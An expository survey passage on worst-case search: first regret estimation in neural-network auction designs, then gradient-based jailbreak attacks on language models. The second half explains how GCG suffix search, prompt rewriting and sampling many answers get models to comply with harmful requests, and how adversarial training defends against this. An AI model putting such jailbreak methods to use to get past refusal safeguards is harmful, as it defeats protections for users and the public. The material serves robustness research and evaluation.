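Gradient search can also test an auction run by a neural network. Bidders report what the items are worth to them, and the network decides who gets each item and what everyone pays. The worst-case input is the false bid that gains one bidder the most compared with bidding honestly. Developers report the average gain their search finds as evidence that bidders have little reason to lie, and they calculate revenue assuming everyone bids honestly. If the search misses profitable lies, bidders have more reason to lie than the reported gain suggests, and the revenue figure is unreliable.

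### Truthful bidding and regret

Suppose a painting is worth 0.80 to a bidder and the only rival bids 0.50. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest bid of 0.80 gains the bidder nothing, while a bid of 0.51 still wins and gains them 0.29. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the honest bid gains 0.30 and no other bid gains more.

A bidder's regret is the most they could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay fixed:

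$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v)=\max_{v_i'}\,u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)$$

Here vᵢ is what the items are worth to bidder i, vᵢ′ is a false report, v₋ᵢ is the set of other bids, and the utility uᵢ is the value of what the bidder wins minus the payment. In the example, regret is just under 0.30 under the first payment rule and zero under the second. An auction is truthful if regret is always zero.

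In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson found the truthful auction with the highest expected revenue for a single item. Nobody has a general solution for several items, even with two bidders and two items, so researchers train neural networks to look for good auctions. In the auctions below, unless stated otherwise, each bidder's value for each item is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and a set of items is worth the sum of the individual items' values. A 3×10 auction has three bidders and ten items.

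### How RegretNet trains against misreports

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method, RegretNet. One part of the network outputs each bidder's probability of winning each item. Another outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value their bid places on their expected winnings. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than those winnings are worth to them.

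Each training update begins with a search. The network stays fixed while gradient ascent changes one bidder's report to raise that bidder's utility, and the same happens for every other bidder in turn. The update then changes the weights to lower

$$-\text{revenue}+\sum_i\lambda_i R_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i R_i\Big)^2$$

where Rᵢ is the average regret that the search found for bidder i. The penalty grows during training. At regular intervals, λᵢ increases by ρRᵢ, and ρ itself rises on a fixed schedule. If ρ is 10 and the search finds an average regret of 0.002, λᵢ goes up by 0.02. If the search finds nothing, λᵢ stays where it is, so the network pays no price for the lies that the search missed.

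The inner loop took 25 steps of size 0.1. Dütting and colleagues saved the misreports and started from them the next time the same training examples came up. Training made at most 80 passes through the data, so one misreport could receive up to 2,000 steps, although the network kept changing as training went on. Mądry's group had instead drawn a new random start each time.

The final test used 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, for every bidder in 10,000 sets of values. That is 20 billion steps per bidder, about 16 times as many as in all of training. Average regret was below 0.001 in the small auctions. In the auction with one bidder and two items, revenue was 0.554, slightly above the 0.550 that the best truthful auction earns, which is possible only because RegretNet is not perfectly truthful.

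### A misreporter network and a regret budget

*Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) replaced RegretNet's inner-loop search during training with a second network that takes the true values and outputs a misreport for each bidder. The method, ALGnet, updates this network 100 times for every update of the auction. RegretNet searches separately for each example, but similar values usually have similar best lies, so a network can reuse what it has learned.

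Rahme and colleagues also replaced RegretNet's changing penalty with a fixed one, based on a theorem about auctions with one bidder. If such an auction has expected revenue P and expected regret R, some truthful auction earns at least

$$P^*=\big(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R}\big)^2$$

In the proof, the bidder chooses among the same outcomes at slightly lower prices. The formula takes the square root of the regret, so even a small regret lowers the guarantee considerably. An auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 guarantees revenue of 0.81, while one with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 guarantees only 0.75. ALGnet also uses the formula for several bidders, though whether it holds for them is an open problem.

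*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which uses attention layers and can handle auctions of different sizes. Its inner loop takes 50 steps. The designer sets a regret budget, for example 0.1% of revenue. Training raises the weight on regret when the search finds more regret than the budget allows and lowers it when the search finds less.

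This rule makes a weak search more harmful than it is in RegretNet, where the penalty weight λᵢ never falls. If the search finds only a tenth of the real regret, training relaxes the penalty until the regret found equals the budget, and the real regret is then ten times what the designer allowed.

### One auction, three different tests

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared how developers had tested four such networks. The fourth, CITransNet, also uses information about the bidders and items.

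| Network | Starts | Steps per start | Step size | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 20,000 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

They then tested three of the networks with one another's settings in the 3×10 auction. The table shows the average regret found.

| Network tested | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
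|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

On RegretNet, a single start with large steps found 96% of the regret that 1,000 starts found. On ALGnet, the network's own settings found less than a third of its regret. On RegretFormer, ALGnet's settings found 28 times as much regret as RegretFormer's own settings and nearly 14 times as much as RegretNet's, with less than a twentieth of the total steps that RegretNet's settings used. No single group of settings was best for all three networks, and the largest budget did not always find the most regret.

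Steps of 0.1 are large when bids range from 0 to 1, so they may jump over RegretFormer's most profitable lies. According to You and colleagues, the search also chooses the run with the highest final utility, which would discard a better misreport found earlier in the run. Pintor's group found the same kind of failure, "silent success", in image attack software.

### Steps, starts and distance

You et al. next varied the number of steps and starts for ALGnet, keeping its step size at 0.001. The table gives regret in thousandths.

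| Steps | 3×10, 300 starts | 3×10, 1,000 starts | 5×10, 300 starts | 5×10, 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 300 (default) | 1.56 | 2.59 | 2.61 | 3.65 |
| 500 | 3.89 | 4.46 | 4.81 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 4.77 | 5.10 | 5.22 |
| 2,000 | 4.67 | 4.78 | 5.16 | 5.24 |

In the 3×10 auction with 300 starts, the regret found by the search rose from 0.00014 at 100 steps to 0.00467 at 2,000 steps, a factor of 33. Increasing the number of starts to 1,000 at 2,000 steps added only 0.00011. Extra starts helped much more when the runs were short, raising the regret found by 66% at the default 300 steps.

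The distance a search can travel probably explains both results. If each step changes a bid by about 0.001, as it would with the optimizer that RegretNet uses, 300 steps change it by at most about 0.3. A random starting bid is on average a third of the range away from the honest bid, and in a nearly truthful auction most good lies should be fairly close to the honest bid. Short runs would succeed only from starts near a good lie, and using more starts makes it more likely that one of them is. A thousand steps can cross the whole range, and regret levels off at about that many steps.

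The table also shows that, for the same total number of steps in the 3×10 auction, 300 starts of 1,000 steps found a regret of 0.00463 in 6.3 hours, while 1,000 starts of 300 steps found 0.00259 in 6.7 hours. The largest search took 47.6 hours for 3×10 and 216.9 hours for 5×10. Dütting and colleagues had trained RegretNet for auctions of these sizes in under 13 hours, so a thorough test can take far longer than the training.

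### A lower bound from single-item lies

A tester can find out whether a search has failed without running a larger one. You and colleagues consider lies about one item at a time, keeping the bidder's other bids honest. Let Rgtᵢⱼ be the most that bidder i can gain by misreporting only item j. Each of these lies is also an allowed lie in the full problem, so

$$\mathrm{Rgt}_i\ \ge\ \max_j \mathrm{Rgt}_{i,j}$$

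The single-item problem can be solved by trying every bid on a grid. With a spacing of 0.001, there are about 1,000 bids per item, so searching ten items separately takes about 10,000 trials per bidder. Trying every combination of bids on all ten items would take about 10³⁰ trials.

For ALGnet's 3×10 auction this lower bound was 0.00217. The default search had reported only 0.00156, less than bidders could gain by lying about just one item. It had missed lies that a simple grid would find, so the difficulty of the full problem does not excuse its low figure.

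A search can pass this check and still miss much of the regret. In the 5×10 auction, the default search found a regret of 0.00248 and the lower bound was 0.00249, but the real regret was at least 0.00524. In the table above, the same settings gave 0.00261, which would have passed the check despite missing at least half the real regret.

A two-item example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose a seller gives both items to a single bidder and charges the higher of the two bids, and the items are worth 0.8 and 0.6 to the bidder. An honest bidder pays 0.8. Bidding zero for only the first item lowers the price to 0.6, bidding zero for only the second changes nothing, and bidding zero for both makes the items free. The best single-item lie therefore gains 0.2, while the true regret is 0.8.

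You and colleagues also add up the single-item gains and call the sum item-wise regret. In this example the sum is also 0.2, so it is not an upper bound on regret, as they acknowledge. It can also be too high. If the seller charges the lower bid instead, either single-item lie saves the bidder 0.6 and the sum is 1.2, but no lie can save more than the 0.6 the bidder pays when bidding honestly. On ALGnet's small auctions, the sum was between 0% and 29% higher than the true regret. Those auctions were nearly truthful, which is where You and colleagues expect the sum to work. On a network with large hidden regret, the sum could be far from the true value.

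### Starting points built from the single-item lies

The single-item results are more useful as starting points for an ordinary gradient search. One start combines the best lie for every item into a single bid. Each of the others uses the best lie for one item and honest bids for the rest. An auction with 10 items therefore needs 11 starts, and these were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet.

RegretFormer needed 240 more starting points. You et al. made 80 by randomly changing the combined lie, 80 by randomly changing the honest bid and 80 by drawing bids uniformly at random. They attribute the need for more starts to RegretFormer's more complicated utility surface, where searches from a few well-chosen starts still ended at poor local maxima.

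They checked the method on ALGnet by exhaustive search in auctions with two items, trying every pair of bids on the grid.

| Auction | Single-item lower bound | Structured starts | Exhaustive search | Hours, structured | Hours, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.00023 | 0.00028 | 0.00028 | 0.012 | 10.5 |
| 2×2 | 0.00059 | 0.00071 | 0.00072 | 0.025 | 25.5 |
| 5×2 | 0.00032 | 0.00038 | 0.00039 | 0.15 | 86.0 |

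ALGnet's default search also came within 0.00001 of the exhaustive result in all three auctions, so the check shows that the new structured search is accurate but not that it is better. The structured search has an advantage with ten items, where exhaustive search is impossible. In the 5×10 auction it found 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, while 1,000 random starts of 2,000 steps found 0.00524 in 216.9 hours. In the 3×10 auction it found 0.00473 in 0.27 hours. You et al. list the benchmark for that auction as 0.00472 in one table and 0.00478 in another. If 0.00478 is correct, the structured search fell about 1% short.

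### The re-test

You et al. then retested the networks with the structured starts. The tighter budget in the table is 0.01% of revenue, and the other RegretFormer rows use 0.1%.

| Auction | Network | Regret, original test | Regret, structured starts | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | RegretNet | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.878 |
| 2×2 | ALGnet | 0.00071 | 0.00072 | 0.880 |
| 2×2 | RegretFormer | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 0.902 |
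| 2×2 | RegretFormer, tighter budget | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | 0.862 |
| 2×5 | RegretFormer | 0.00154 | 0.04255 | 2.46 |
| 3×10 | RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| 3×10 | ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| 3×10 | RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |
| 5×10 | RegretNet | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 6.76 |
| 5×10 | ALGnet | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 6.74 |

RegretNet's figures barely changed, except for an 11% rise in the largest auction. ALGnet's regret tripled in the 3×10 auction and doubled in the 5×10 one. ALGnet had looked about twice as truthful as RegretNet in the original tests of the 5×10 auction, but the two are almost level in the new test. CITransNet's regret rose from 0.00011 to 0.00069 in one auction and from 0.00024 to 0.00482 in a larger one.

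In the 3×10 auction, the largest in which RegretFormer was re-tested, the stronger search found about 71 times as much regret as the original search, although the paper's text says "over 40 times". In the 2×2 auction with the tighter budget, it found more than 400 times as much. Tightening the budget tenfold had reduced the regret found by the original search by 93%, but it reduced the regret found by the stronger search by only 15%, so training had mostly made profitable lies harder for the original search to find.

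Ivanov's group had looked for this problem. They tested RegretFormer with misreports found on other networks, and they trained other networks to imitate it and searched those. Both checks found at most slightly higher regret. But both used the same kind of gradient search with steps of 0.1, so changing the network would help little if the search itself was weak. In the 3×10 auction, measured regret was 1.03 times the budget with 50 steps in training but 0.88 times with 1,000 steps in validation. That could have raised suspicion, because a longer search should normally find more regret.

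The size of RegretFormer's regret is less certain than its existence. Ivanov and colleagues published a regret of 0.00179 per bidder for the 3×10 auction, about a third of the 0.00517 that You's group lists as the original result. The figures from You's group may be totals across bidders for this network, since three times 0.00179 is about 0.0054, or the group may have tested a copy with higher regret.

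A profitable lie is proof of regret only if the bids stay between 0 and 1. You et al. call their search projected, but the update they print has no step that projects bids back into this range. They also randomly changed RegretFormer's starting bids, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so many bids would fall outside the range unless the code clips them. They ran exhaustive search only on ALGnet. Running it on the 2×2 RegretFormer would be a good independent check, because two items are few enough to search exhaustively and the reported regret there is large.

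### Revenue that depends on honest bids

Ivanov and colleagues reported that RegretFormer earned more than RegretNet at the same regret, with revenue of 6.12 against 5.59 in the 3×10 auction. The re-test removes the basis for that comparison. The three bidders' possible gains from lying add up to 18% of revenue if the regret of 0.3658 is an average per bidder, or 6% if it is the total. The seller would not necessarily lose that much, because one bidder's lie also changes what the others win and pay. But the revenue of 6.18 assumes that bidders tell the truth despite a large incentive to lie.

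Rahme's formula gives a rough idea of how much the regret matters, though nobody has proved it for three bidders. Applied to RegretFormer's revenue and original regret, the formula would guarantee a truthful auction earning about 5.6. With the new regret figure, the guarantee falls to 2.1, or 3.5 if that figure is a total. Selling the ten items in separate Myerson auctions is exactly truthful and earns 5.31.

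The formula also changes the order of the other two networks. With the original figures, it guarantees 5.23 for ALGnet and 5.22 for RegretNet. After the re-test, ALGnet's guarantee falls to 5.00, while RegretNet's stays at 5.22. These are minimums, so better truthful auctions may exist, but both networks' regret is too large for the formula to show that either improves on selling the items separately.

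### Computing regret exactly

Doubts about the search predate this re-test. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) applied the exact verification methods used for small image classifiers to RegretNet. They first had to replace two of the network's smooth functions with piecewise linear ones, which a solver can represent exactly. The payment was also difficult to verify because it multiplies a fraction by the value of the winnings. They either used a slower solver that can handle such products or let the network output payments directly, with a penalty for charging bidders too much.

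Gradient search with 1,000 steps found between 53% and 84% of the exact average regret, depending on the network and bidder. On one 2×2 network, it found 0.006 when the exact figure was 0.011. The gradient-search and exact averages come from different random samples, but exact regret was higher in all nine comparisons. In You's re-test, RegretNet's regret with two items did not change, but the networks differed and RegretNet's original test had already used 1,000 starts.

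In the exact results for the 2×2 auctions, most bidders had little to gain by lying, but for a few sets of values the regret was around 0.1, roughly ten times the average. A bidder with those values has a good reason to lie even if the average regret is low.

Each solution covers one bidder and one set of values. The solver took about 5 seconds for a 3×2 auction, 72 seconds for 3×3 and 161 seconds for 2×3. At 161 seconds each, checking one bidder on 10,000 sets of values would take almost 19 days. Curry and colleagues tested no auctions larger than three bidders and three items, so exact regret is not available for the ten-item auctions, where the gradient searches' results differed most.

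*Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) presents a statistical method that predicts the regret of each set of bids and uses an acceptance rule to keep the maximum regret at a requested level. Its revenue is competitive with RegretNet's. If the regret data behind such a rule come from a gradient search, the rule won't account for any regret the search misses.

### Auctions that need no search

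A designer can avoid the search by making lies unprofitable. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) trains a network that offers each bidder a menu of items and prices, which depends only on the other bidders' bids. Suppose the menu offers the first item for 0.4, the second for 0.5, both for 0.8, or nothing for free. A bidder who values the items at 0.7 and 0.6 would gain 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0 from these choices. The auction picks the choice that is best according to the bidder's report, so an honest bidder gets both items. A lie cannot change the menu, so it cannot get the bidder a better result.

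Two bidders may choose the same item. GemNet's training penalizes such conflicts, and a solver then removes any that remain by adjusting prices on a grid of possible bids. The solver leaves a safety margin at each grid point, large enough to cover the most that the menus can change before the next point. The finished auction is exactly truthful for all bids, including those between grid points.

The next table compares its revenue with the best older truthful method and with the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer.

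| Auction | GemNet | Best older truthful method | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.908 |
| 2×5 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.44 |
| 3×3 | 1.675 | 1.632 | 1.681 |
| 3×5 | 3.124 | 2.801 | 2.651 |

Requiring exact truthfulness lowered reported revenue by at most about 5% in these auctions, and in the 3×5 auction GemNet earned more. Wang and colleagues warn that the regret-based networks may have more regret than their search found, so the real loss could be smaller. In the 2×2 auction, GemNet earned 0.878, the same revenue that Dütting and colleagues had reported for RegretNet. This supports Dütting and colleagues' view that RegretNet's small regret did not explain its advantage over earlier truthful auctions.

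*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) computes a certified upper limit on what any truthful auction can earn. The limit is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue for 2×2 auctions and within 3.7% for 3×2. If GemNet's 2×2 revenue is 0.878, as in its table (its text gives 0.898), the 2×2 limit is about 0.894, and the 0.908 published for RegretFormer is more than any truthful auction could earn. Jiang and colleagues report that RegretNet-type networks can exceed the limit and conclude that lies inflate the revenue.

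An auction whose revenue exceeds the truthful maximum must have regret, even if no search has found a profitable lie. With one bidder, Rahme's formula also gives a lower bound on that regret. You's group measured revenue of 0.575 for RegretFormer in the 1×2 auction, where the truthful maximum is 0.550, so its regret must be at least (√0.575 − √0.550)², or about 0.0003. The structured search found regret of 0.0017.

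## Language models: search budgets for prompts and for training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Text can only change by whole tokens, so a search cannot simply take a small step along the gradient. Testers still use gradients to look for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, but each step takes far more computation than in a search over images.

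### Testing candidate tokens

The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The search adds a short string of tokens to a request and changes them one at a time to make a chosen reply more likely. The loss is the negative log of that reply's probability, so the search lowers the loss instead of raising it. In each step, one backward pass estimates how much each token replacement at each position would change the loss. The search then samples a few hundred of the most promising replacements, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the text with the lowest loss.

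The gradient can only suggest replacements, because a swap has a fixed size. Suppose that a single number e describes each token, that the current token has e = 0, and that the loss is

$$L = 2 - e + 0.4e^2$$

The slope at e = 0 is −1, so the gradient predicts a loss of 1.5 for a token at e = 0.5 and a loss of −1 for a token at e = 3. The actual losses are 1.6 and 2.6, so the token that the gradient ranks first raises the loss from its starting value of 2. An image search could take a smaller step in the same direction, but a token search has to compute the candidates' actual losses. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. Some of the searches in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) don't use the gradient and draw replacements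 from the whole vocabulary.

*ADAPT* (2026) traces the gradient estimate to 2018 work by Ebrahimi and others. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a 2020 method, AutoPrompt, that used the estimate in much the same way. AutoPrompt chose which position to change before testing candidates, whereas GCG tests candidates at all positions together. The original GCG paper reports that GCG's approach made the search much stronger for the same number of forward passes.

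Those forward passes account for nearly all the computation. A common setting is 512 candidates per step. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, one such step requires about as much as 170 PGD steps on a text of the same length.

### Budgets without an ε

Image attacks can be compared with each other because they share a limit on how much each pixel may change. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models, points out that text has no natural equivalent. A user can usually type almost anything. A tester can limit the search to 20 added tokens, which still leaves about 10^100 possible strings with a vocabulary of 100,000, but a real attacker could add more.

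Testers limit the search effort, measured in queries (runs of the model), elapsed time or FLOPs. FLOPs do not depend on the hardware and can be used to compare very different attacks. A forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. Query counts can be misleading because some papers count a whole GCG step as one query, even though it runs the model on more than a hundred candidates.

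### Risk against compute

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how attack success grows with FLOPs. It compares GCG with two attacks that need no gradients. In one, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and the other uses prewritten templates. The paper uses 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and another language model to judge the answers.

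For each attack and model, they plotted the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average compute spent per request. A request uses no more compute once the attack on it succeeds. The second column below gives the compute at which the share reached 50%, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations). The other columns give the share after ten steps. The four Tulu models have 8 billion parameters each and come from successive stages of training.

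| Model | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG, success | Rewriting, success | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | never reached | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
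| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never reached | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, text found on another model | never reached | 15% | – | – |

Breaking half the requests took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of that increase is due to model size, because the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. The rest corresponds to only about a third more steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG, and the fall in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence of this than the increase in compute.

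The search also reached the 50% mark very early. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 128 candidates per step and counted the gradient as three more forward passes. For a text of 100 tokens, one step takes 13 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 183 on the largest, not counting the final answer and the judge. The reported totals therefore correspond to an average of about one and a half steps on the smallest model and two on the largest. The first attempt comes before any optimization, so reaching 50% on the smallest model took hardly any search.

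The absolute figures are uncertain. By the paper's formula, an 8-billion-parameter judge reading 1,800 tokens adds 29 TFLOPs to each step. That is more than the 20.0 TFLOPs reported for the whole search on the smallest model, so the totals must count the judge in some other way.

### What "never reached" means after ten steps

Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every search after ten steps, which is very few for GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the original method usually takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per attack, or several hundred steps at 512 candidates each. The GCG runs in *AdversariaLLM*, which used requests from HarmBench, appear to have taken 250 steps.

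Researchers also run the same search for long periods on harmless tasks. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) uses it to find gibberish that makes a model produce chosen text, and *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses it to reconstruct an input from a model's output. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs it for 3,000 steps.

| Source | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
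| Ehghaghi and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, shorter test | 100 | 512 | 51,200 |
| *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, longest test | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| *Talking Nonsense* | 1,000 | 256 | 256,000 |
| *GPT, But Backwards* | 700 | 700 | 490,000 |

The ten-step search tested 0.5% as many candidates as the 500-step search. "Never reached" therefore means only that the search did not reach 50% within ten steps. A longer search might have, so the result does not show that the model is robust. For example, GCG never reached 50% on the original Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but rewriting succeeded on 98% of the requests and passed 50% after only 31.3 TFLOPs.

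The short budget also makes some of the paper's comparisons hard to interpret. Extra safety training seems to have made the Qwen3 model easier to attack with GCG, raising success from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings GCG finds. GCG may also need more steps on the original model, as PGD did on networks trained with logit pairing. When text found on a small model was tried on a larger one, success levelled off at 15%. The paper concludes that more compute would not help, but ten steps are too few to show that.

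### One more step or one more answer

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Most tests of GCG use only one answer, generated after the search has finished. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examines how a tester should divide a fixed budget between improving the prompt and drawing more answers.

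One GCG step takes as much compute as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, and a step of the other four attacks tested takes as much as 35 to 392 answers. A 250-step GCG search therefore uses as much compute as 23,000 answers. The next table shows the share of 100 HarmBench requests for which GCG produced at least one harmful answer. "Circuit breakers" are a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The last model in the table has learned to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply.

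| Model | 5 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to resume refusing | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

On the first three models, searching with five steps and 50 answers found more failures than 250 steps and one answer, and used about 1/45 of the compute. Like a restart, each extra answer is another chance to find a failure. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, it takes about 150 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

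The number of steps still matters once the tester draws enough answers. With 50 answers each, increasing the steps from 5 to 250 raised the success rate by 33 to 48 percentage points on three of the models. The Llama 2 model failed on 52% of the requests when both budgets were increased, but on only 4% in the fourth column, which alone would make the model look nearly safe.

The first few search steps may achieve very little. On Llama 3.1, sampling 50 answers without any search succeeded on 46% of the requests, the same rate as after five GCG steps. The two tests may have differed in how randomly the model chose its tokens, but the result is another reason to be wary of a ten-step limit.

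Beyer and colleagues found that drawing 100 to 200 answers per request was the most efficient way to match the harm found by the standard tests. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most they tried. Drawing more answers raised success by up to 37 points with the same compute, or reached the same success with as little as a hundredth of the compute.

The number of answers also changed the order of the models. After 250 steps, Gemma looked more robust than Llama 3.1 with one answer (20% against 37%) but less robust with 50 (87% against 79%). The gap with 50 answers is only about 1.5 standard errors on 100 requests, so Gemma may not be the weaker model, but its apparent advantage disappeared. The number of answers also affected which search objective looked better. With one answer, an alternative objective that encourages varied replies did worse than the usual one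 on Llama 3.1 (29% against 37%), but with 50 it did better (84% against 79%).

More answers also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that mistakes one harmless answer in a thousand for a harmful one has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 200 harmless answers. The measured success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low, unlike in an image test. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge designed to give few false alarms and checked some of its decisions against human labels.

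### What to record

*AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for every attack, and it separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample answers. A single total would hide the difference between GCG, which uses almost all its compute to find the prompt, and an attack that makes small random edits and samples thousands of answers.

In some configurations of *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, the search for each request starts from the string found for the previous one. The step count for a later request then leaves out the steps spent on earlier ones, and the result can depend on the order of the requests. The paper compares this with starting every request from the same fixed string. It also records the steps actually run, the candidates tested, the gradient passes and why each search stopped.

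The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox tests the prompt after every step, because the last prompt may not be the best. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) gives an extreme example from a search that changes a model's input vectors directly. For inputs 100 vectors long, the success rate was 72% after 100 steps, 38% after 500 and 18% after 1,000. The paper judged only the answers at those step counts, so it missed successes from earlier in the run, much as PGD software did when it returned the last image. The search probably kept lowering its loss after the answers had stopped making sense.

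A token search can also leave the permitted set by finding sequences that no typed text can produce, because the tokenizer sometimes merges neighbouring pieces. Older tools checked only the added string and missed merges where it meets the surrounding text. When *AdversariaLLM* checked the whole conversation, it rejected 2% more sequences, and 94% of 3,000 GCG runs contained at least one of them. Some errors had instead made attacks look too weak. Correcting these and other token-handling faults raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, data and weights.

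### Training against changes to internal vectors

GCG is too slow for the inner loop of most adversarial training. R2D2, an early method that used GCG in training, ran about five steps per example, which took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. One weight update took 26 minutes on a single GPU.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided tokens by searching over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. Embeddings can change by any amount, so ordinary PGD works and ε returns. The search could move each token's embedding by a Euclidean distance of at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. It took ten steps towards a specific harmful answer ŷ. Training then lowered

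$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

where f gives the probability of an answer, y is a refusal and δ is the change that the search found. The first term makes the refusal more likely under that change, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The method, called CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. A variant called CAPO does without them by comparing the model's answers with those of the original model.

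Ten steps take 20 passes per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and one update took 3.2 seconds. Xhonneux and colleagues report that a whole CAPO run took 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. Their total of 234,000 passes for CAT looks too low, because 780 updates on 64 examples each, at 20 passes per example, would take about a million. CAT would then take about 166 times fewer passes than R2D2, which is still a large reduction.

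A model that resists these small changes may still be vulnerable to text attacks. The changes allowed during training are probably too small to turn one token into another, and GCG adds tokens instead of altering existing ones. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested the trained models with GCG and two other text attacks. Robustness improved on average for all the models. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, the rewriting attack succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. The rewriting attack still succeeded often on two other models. On Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, none of the three attacks succeeded, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level.

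They also found that a model's loss under the embedding search closely predicted its loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99, and suggested using the faster search as a substitute in testing. If they used the standard test, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models. The models also tended to refuse requests phrased like the training data, even harmless ones, and to accept the same requests when they were reworded.

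Training with a single step of size ε produced models that were similarly robust to those trained with ten steps, but slightly less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues do not report the sudden collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers, though their tests were small. Other developers have also kept the inner loop short. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to ignore instructions planted in the data they read, tries five and ten steps on ten added vectors.

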